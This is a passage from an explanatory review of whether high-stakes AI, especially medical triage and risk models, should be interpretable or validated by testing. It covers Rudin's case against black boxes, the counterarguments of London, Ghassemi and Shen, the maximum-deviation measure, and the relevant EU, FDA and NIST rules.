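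Lee and colleagues accept that such successes are not typical. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A feature found in cases written by physicians might similarly fail on messages written by patients. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in advance what a change should do, so that a test can prove them wrong.

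*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also concedes that simpler methods often work better. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, changing the prompt or training the model further often steered language models more effectively than interpretability methods did. The paper concludes that researchers should always include these alternatives in their comparisons. In the triage experiment, Basu and colleagues tried a prompt that drew attention to signs of urgency, but only with Steerling. The same prompt might have corrected more than 19 of Qwen's misses, without access to the network's activations.

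Basu and colleagues suggest that the probe might be more useful for raising an alarm than for guiding corrections. A hospital could run it alongside the language model and alert a nurse whenever the probe detected a hazard that the model had not mentioned. If the probe were right for 96% of hazards and 96% of benign messages, then among 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, it would flag about 58 hazards and 38 benign messages. Most of its alarms would be justified, and the nurse could decide what to do without knowing why the model had missed the hazard. But the collection contained only 12 hazards from real patients, too few to show whether the probe would work that well in a hospital.

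## Should high-stakes models be required to be interpretable?

Some researchers would object to using a language model for triage, even with an alarm like the probe, because they want decisions about health or liberty to rest on models that people can interpret. Their critics would rather put the effort into testing.

### Models that need no added explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes with added explanations. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so a person can follow the calculation behind each output. An added explanation is usually a second model that approximates the first. It cannot match the black box on every input, or the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other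 10%, and it can fail silently too because the user cannot tell which cases those are.

This argument is strongest against imitations of a model, such as ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS. It is weaker against a method like HiResCAM, which shows exactly what each position contributed in the last step of certain networks. Its map is still incomplete, because it does not show how the network computed the inputs to that step.

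Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries, roughly the number COMPAS needs, will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms for a model that uses three factors.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS comes from CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules with the lowest score, which is the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a list of 3 rules that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.37 and a list of 12 rules that gets 31% wrong scores 0.43, so CORELS selects the shorter list. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found three rules that use only age, sex and prior offences. Their true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

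Rudin argues that a simpler model need not be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. She calls the opposite view, which many researchers hold, a myth. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

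Rudin's case is harder to make for images, where a single pixel means nothing. She argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. But in the audit of bird classifiers by Saralajew and colleagues, the scores from the most restricted concept model identified the species less than half the time. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to Rudin that many real problems are too complex for such models. Simple models can also fail silently, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

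Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the ban in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and says that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Proving that no such model exists is very hard, so this version comes close to a general ban. The reporting rule looks more practical, because a company could comply by training a few more models, and a hospital would learn how much accuracy the black box adds. Rudin warns that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

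### Testing instead of explaining

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts an argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. London holds that patients need a treatment to work more than they need their doctor to know why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because choosing a simpler but less accurate model puts patients at risk.

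In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They examine the hope that explanations would earn health workers' trust and make a model's decisions transparent. They recommend rigorous validation instead, because current explanation methods can mislead in individual cases. This validation should be both internal, on patients like those in the model's training data, and external, on patients from elsewhere.

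The comparison with drugs has limits, because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients and the alert threshold, as the pneumonia and sepsis studies showed. To be 95% confident that a model fails silently in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers also need about 3,000 cases in a row with no silent failure. Even then, the result covers only patients like those in the test.

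A model can also pass testing and still be dangerous in use. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The models' low risk scores for these patients would look correct in a test on similar records. But if a hospital used the scores to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

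Anyone who could read such a model would see that asthma counted in the patient's favour. Defenders of validation rightly reply that the predictions were correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different decision. But somebody has to notice the difference before patients are harmed, and the weight for asthma is an obvious clue. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues more generally that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over AI. The pneumonia example supports this for models that people can read, but much less clearly for heat maps.

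Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the most formal case for testing. He treats an AI system as a function that always returns the same output for the same input once its random settings are fixed. Trusting the system means estimating how likely it is to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the data, the task and what counts as success. A contract might require a model to catch 90% of pneumonia cases among one hospital's patients. People who can run the model as often as they like, on any data, can measure this directly without seeing inside it, so Shen argues that interpretability is not necessary for trust.

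Shen adds that interpretability is usually not sufficient. Programmers test complex software even when they can read every line, and some programs have to be run before anyone can work out how they behave.

The main difficulty is the assumption that people can test a model on whatever data they like. A hospital can run a model on any X-ray it has, but it needs a confirmed diagnosis to check the output, and it has no images from a scanner it has yet to buy. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort and that people often cannot say exactly what they want from a model. He therefore values interpretability mainly for finding faults. In one example, an image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which is good evidence that it will fail on sauce without a spoon, but finding a dozen sensible reasons for a classifier's outputs would not establish that it works.

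### What doctors do with an output

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, experts often reject its advice, even when following it would give better results overall. They do this more often when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a black box they ignore.

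Suppose, for example, that a doctor working alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, a black box 95% and an interpretable model 90%. Suppose also that the doctor follows the black box 50% of the time and the interpretable model 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right.

| Per 1,000 patients | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 50 | 100 |
| Model's errors that the doctor follows | 25 | 90 |
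| Patients diagnosed correctly | 875 | 890 |

The interpretable model leads to more correct diagnoses, but the doctor also follows more than three times as many of its errors. Hatherley and colleagues therefore make a good case that interpretability helps get models used, but not necessarily that it remedies silent failure. It would do so only if doctors followed the model less often when it was wrong, and in many of the user studies explanations did not have this effect.

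The importance of accuracy also depends on the job. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said the tool didn't have to be very accurate, because pathologists would examine those areas themselves.

Hatherley and colleagues do not think that explanations added to a black box can settle the dispute. If a tool rates a patient's breast scan as high risk and highlights a region, a doctor who disagrees learns which region the rating was based on but not why the rating is a good one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even an approximate explanation can help users understand how a black box behaves, make clinicians more accurate when they work with it, and help them justify their decisions. The experiment with hospital clinicians only partly supports this, because explanations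 did not protect them from the model that the researchers had biased.

Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. If the same reasoning applied outside medicine, the case for requiring interpretability would be strongest for automated cars, which act before anyone can check their outputs. But cars rely heavily on camera images, and interpretable models are especially hard to build for images.

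### The largest gap from a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, connect interpretability to a number that measures safety more directly. Their "maximum deviation" is the largest gap between a model's output and that of a reference model that people already trust:

Maximum deviation = largest value of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)) for any *x* in *C*

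Here *f* is the new model, *f*₀ is the reference, and *D* measures the gap between their outputs, such as the difference between two probabilities. *C*, the certification set, contains every input the model could receive. It includes unlikely cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, who would hardly affect an average over ordinary patients.

The calculation is easy for decision trees, because a tree sorts all possible inputs into a limited number of groups and gives every input in a group the same output. Suppose a trusted tree predicts the risk of death from pneumonia from age alone, and a new tree predicts it from asthma alone. The figures are invented.

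| Patient | Trusted tree | New tree | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no asthma | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Under 65, asthma | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| 65 or over, no asthma | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| 65 or over, asthma | 20% | 3% | 17 |

These four comparisons cover every possible patient. The maximum deviation is 17 percentage points. The table also shows which patients to investigate, and that is at least as useful as knowing the maximum deviation.

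Additive models are also manageable because they sum a separate contribution from each feature, so a program can find the most extreme contribution from each feature on its own. With ten features that each have ten possible values, it checks 100 contributions instead of 10 billion combinations. If the reference is a tree, the program repeats this for each of the tree's groups to find the highest and lowest outputs.

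In a deep network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so this shortcut is unavailable. Wei and colleagues can search a black box by trying many inputs, but with a weaker guarantee of coming close to the largest gap. They leave methods for neural networks to later work. For forests of many decision trees, they can calculate upper and lower limits on the gap.

They tried the method on American mortgage data, with a decision tree as the reference and an additive model as the possible replacement. The additive model's estimated chances of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was above 52%. It counted preapproval requests in their favor, and an expert might decide that the tree was right to reject them. The additive model's estimates fell furthest below the tree's for a group of applicants to whom the tree gave a 65% chance of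 approval. Within that group, the gap was largest for people with low incomes, high debts and loans as large as the value of the property. An expert might prefer the additive model for these applicants.

A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. In another test, on income data, the search found an odd dip in the new model's output for people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably a quirk of the data.

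The method depends heavily on the reference model, which could be an established medical risk score, a model that experts have checked, or one with a long record of use. If both models make the same error, the gap between them is zero. For example, the natural reference for a new X-ray network might be an older network that relies on the same side markers. It is also hard to specify every realistic X-ray, so Wei and colleagues suggest including everything within a certain distance of real examples.

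A hospital with a good reference model can also run both models on each patient and flag large gaps between their outputs, even if the new model is a black box. If the new model is interpretable, engineers can find the worst gap before the model is used on any patient.

### What the rules ask for

Existing rules mostly require information and human control, not a particular kind of model. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that triage emergency patients. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires that human overseers can detect anomalies, override the system's outputs and stop it. Under Article 86, people significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role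 and the main elements of the decision.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These articles mostly don't apply to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions based solely on automated processing. Rudin complained that the law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered her in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough,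 but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see.

Shen notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to name the main factors behind a refusal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on testing. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for different patient groups and tell users about known limitations. According to Wei and colleagues, a manufacturer that changes an approved device must seek a new approval or show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one. They suggest using a small maximum deviation as evidence of equivalence, but the FDA does not require this.

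The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, comes closest to addressing silent failure. Its voluntary *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) include "knowledge limits", the principle that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it cannot find a bird.

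| Rule | Warning | Reason | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Enough information to interpret outputs | Power to override or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, on request after a decision | No |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | No | Yes, on request | Right to contest the decision |
| FDA draft guidance | Known limitations, but not individual errors | General information about the model | No |
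| NIST, "knowledge limits" | Yes, by withholding an output | No | No |

None of these provisions names a measure of interpretability or sets a minimum score. NIST also does not say how much confidence is sufficient. A developer could therefore choose a threshold that a network passes because it is 99% confident about a photograph of something absent from its training data.
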